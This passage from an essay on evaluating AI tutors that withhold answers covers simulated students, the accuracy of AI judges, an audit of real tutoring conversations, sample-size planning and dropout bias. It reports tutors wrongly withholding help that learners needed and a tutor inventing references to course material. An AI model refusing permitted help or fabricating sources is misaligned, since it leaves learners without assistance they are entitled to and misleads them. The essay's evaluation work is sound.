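- The checker sends back at most 5% of the tutor's replies to honest requests for help with code, and blocks none of them outright.
- At least 95% of replies stay within the permitted level of help when students push for more.
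- Nobody passes an exam by manipulating the tutor or because the grading failed.

The second criterion is the most unusual, and the first version failed it. The checker rejected 43% of replies to honest requests, partly because the tutor had invented references to course material and partly because the permitted level of help was too low for someone with a bug to fix. Pisan got the rate down to zero by recording the reason for every rejection and fixing the causes one at a time. With only the failure rate to go on, Pisan might have made the checker more lenient, which wouldn't have stopped the tutor from inventing references.

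No students took part. Each run used about two dozen messages from scripted characters, which is enough to find faults but not to show that the failure rate is below 5%. Even with no failures in 24 messages, the true rate could be as high as about 12%, and it could be higher still for honest requests, which were only some of the messages. A team would need about 59 consecutive honest requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is under 5%. Pisan paid less than a dollar per run, so a team could afford to test more than two dozen messages.

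### Simulated students and AI judges

Both of these tests use simulated students. The students in SafeTutors follow a script, so they send the same next message whatever the tutor says. Hazra and colleagues report very little learning during the conversations, but students whose messages are fixed in advance can hardly show any.

A language model that plays the student can at least react, but it can already solve 2 + 3x = 20 and has to act as if it can't. It may therefore drop Ines's mistake of adding 2 and 3x to get 5x after one mild hint. Testers can check for this by giving the simulated student the hints that real students received and comparing what happens next. Users of the chemistry tutor that Ahtisham and colleagues analysed recovered about 40% of the time at the first sign of trouble. If a simulated student recovers 90% of the time from the same messages, the test will greatly overstate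 how well hints work.

Real students also put less pressure on a tutor than scripted ones do. For *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues collected 142,526 messages from 309 students in a university cybersecurity course. Only 3.5% of the messages asked for a full solution, and more than half of the conversations contained three student messages or fewer. Students more often pasted in an error or asked whether their idea was right. A test made up only of demands for the answer would miss most of the decisions a tutor has to make.

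AI judges need checking too. When Macina and colleagues gave ordinary language models written instructions for judging, the models picked the expert teacher's reply over the novice's less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports a worse result for Prometheus 2, a model built for judging, whose scores correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human labels on MRBench.

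A judge can also be consistently wrong. *SIT-Eval* (2026) scores tutors turn by turn on 100 mathematics problems, and most of its scores barely change when the researchers repeat the test. This suggests that chance has little effect on those scores, but a judge that mistakes patience for good teaching will do so every time. In one of Pisan's early runs, the AI auditor found that only 54% of replies stayed within the permitted help, when the true figure was about 77%. The auditor hadn't received the course material the tutor was citing, so it rejected legitimate references as unsupported.

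Small error rates in a judge matter most when the fault it looks for is rare. Suppose a tutor wrongly withholds in 5% of its replies, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the good ones. It will report a rate of

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%

and about seven in ten of its flags will be false alarms. The team might then loosen a tutor that needed no change.

To check an AI judge, at least two teachers should label a couple of hundred replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include plenty of cases where giving the answer was right, and the team should count the judge's errors separately for answers given too soon and answers withheld too long. Teachers will disagree on some cases, and the judge can't be expected to settle those.

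### An audit of 379 real conversations

Once real learners use the tutor, a team can read what it told them. Tompkins and colleagues did this with a sample of 379 conversations from the cybersecurity course. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to guide students with questions and avoid giving answers. Two people began classifying the tutor's last message in each conversation. Once they agreed well (0.83), one of them classified the rest.

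| The tutor's last message | Share |
|---|---|
| Told the student what to do, without the solution | 46% |
| Broke the problem into steps or explained an idea | 27% |
| Gave the solution | 15% |
| Was too general to classify | 10% |
| Asked a probing question | 2% |

A tutor instructed to ask questions mostly gave directions. Eleven conversations in the sample ended with a request for the full solution, and the tutor gave it in five of them. Eleven is too few for a reliable rate, but the tutor answered similar requests with a solution in some conversations and guidance in others, which suggests that chance played a part.

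The researchers looked only at last messages. Students tend to leave once they have a solution, so the researchers may have overestimated how often the tutor gave one. They may also have missed solutions that came earlier. More importantly, they didn't record whether giving the solution was right. Some of the 15% may have been excellent decisions, and some of the 46% may have gone to students who had been stuck for an hour.

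A team that copies this audit should therefore label each message with what the tutor gave and what a teacher who could see the learner's record would have given. It should also sample more heavily from conversations that learners abandoned, where over-withholding is most likely to appear. In the end-of-course survey, 57% of students said they had stopped using the tutor or used it less. The most common reason was that it was bad at harder problems. Another 28 complaints were about repetition, including one that the tutor "just keeps going in the same circle".

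### Whether anyone learned

Teachers and AI judges can't tell from a transcript what Ines will remember. The quickest measure of learning is whether she gets the next equation right on her first try without help. Most practice software already records this, so a team can compare two policies within a week by assigning learners to them at random. The software should shuffle the order of the problems, because otherwise a policy may look bad only because a hard problem came after it was used.

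Success on the next problem doesn't always mean that a student will remember the method. Ines may copy the pattern of a worked example and forget it by Friday, much as the rereaders in the memory experiment lost their early lead. The decisive test is whether she can solve new problems without the tutor a week or more later. Finishing exercises with the tutor's help can't replace that test, and Tompkins and colleagues warn that the completion rates in their own study don't necessarily reflect learning.

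Pisan plans a study of this kind, with a test two weeks after a unit. Some students will have no tutor, some the usual one, and some a version in which the instructor has allowed full explanations. Comparing the two tutors would come close to isolating the effect of withholding answers.

Such a study needs more learners than most teams expect. For two equal groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

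learners per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. For d = 0.24, the gain from guided correction in the fence experiment, that comes to 15.7 / 0.0576, or about 270 learners in each group. The number changes a lot with the circumstances.

| Situation | Learners per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.24 | 273 |
| The same, if a fifth of learners miss the later test | 341 |
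| The same, with a pretest that correlates at 0.6 with the later test | 175 |
| The same, with random assignment of whole classes of 25 | about 930 |
| A difference of 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| A benefit that differs by 0.24 between weaker and stronger learners | about 1,090 |
| Ruling out a loss of more than 0.10 from a looser policy | about 1,570 |

The figure for classes assumes that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes. The last row assumes that the two policies work equally well. That row matters because a team often wants to show that giving more help does no harm, and a small study can't show this just by finding no difference.

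Studies of this size are possible. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, after AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring. AI and expert human tutoring were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than a limit the researchers had set. The study compared tutors, not rules for withholding answers, but a company with a million users could test its own policy in the same way.

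### Who benefits and who leaves

An average can hide a policy that helps strong students and fails weak ones. The expertise reversal effect is a good reason to expect such differences, so prior knowledge is the most important factor to divide the results by, and the team should measure it before anyone uses the tutor. Age, first language and accessibility needs also matter. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which covers students with challenging behaviours, bases its criteria on what has worked or backfired for the particular student, so the same reply can pass for one student and fail for another.

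For each group, the team should report how often the tutor gave answers too soon, how often it wrongly withheld them, how long learners waited to be given an answer, and how they did on the next problem and the later test. It should also report how many learners left before finishing and, if learners will say, how many used another chatbot.

Dropout can make a strict tutor look better than it is. Suppose 100 learners use a strict tutor and 30 quit, while the other 70 average 70% on the later test. With a looser tutor, only 10 of 100 quit, and the other 90 average 66%. The strict tutor appears four points better. But if everyone who quit would have scored 50%, the average for all 100 learners is 64.0% with the strict tutor and 64.4% with the looser one. The team should therefore invite people who quit to take the test anyway and count them in the group they started in.

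### When to loosen the policy and when to tighten it

The team should decide how it will respond to each possible result before seeing any, or it will be tempted to explain away the ones it doesn't like. The rules below are proposals, and a team would have to add its own thresholds.

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Teachers find that the tutor often withholds from people who are checking finished work | Loosen for that kind of request |
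| Learners do as well on the later test when they get the answer sooner | Loosen, because it saves them time |
| Strict withholding raises test scores among those who stay, but the gain disappears when the team counts everyone | Loosen, or offer a quicker route to the answer |
| Learners finish more practice but score lower on the later test | Tighten, starting with those who request an answer before trying |
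| Learners copy a released answer and then miss the next problem | Keep the release, but follow it with a similar problem to do alone |
| Stricter help benefits strong learners and harms weak ones | Set the level by prior knowledge and not for everyone |

Wrongly withheld answers in the 200-case test are reason enough to loosen the tutor for those cases at once, since the fix is easy and the teachers already agree. Tightening the policy for everyone requires more evidence than a drop in revealed answers, because every learner would have to do more. If the later test shows no clear difference between two policies, the one that takes less of the learners' time is better for ordinary practice, and at the pace of the fence experiment it could let Ines go to bed twelve minutes earlier.
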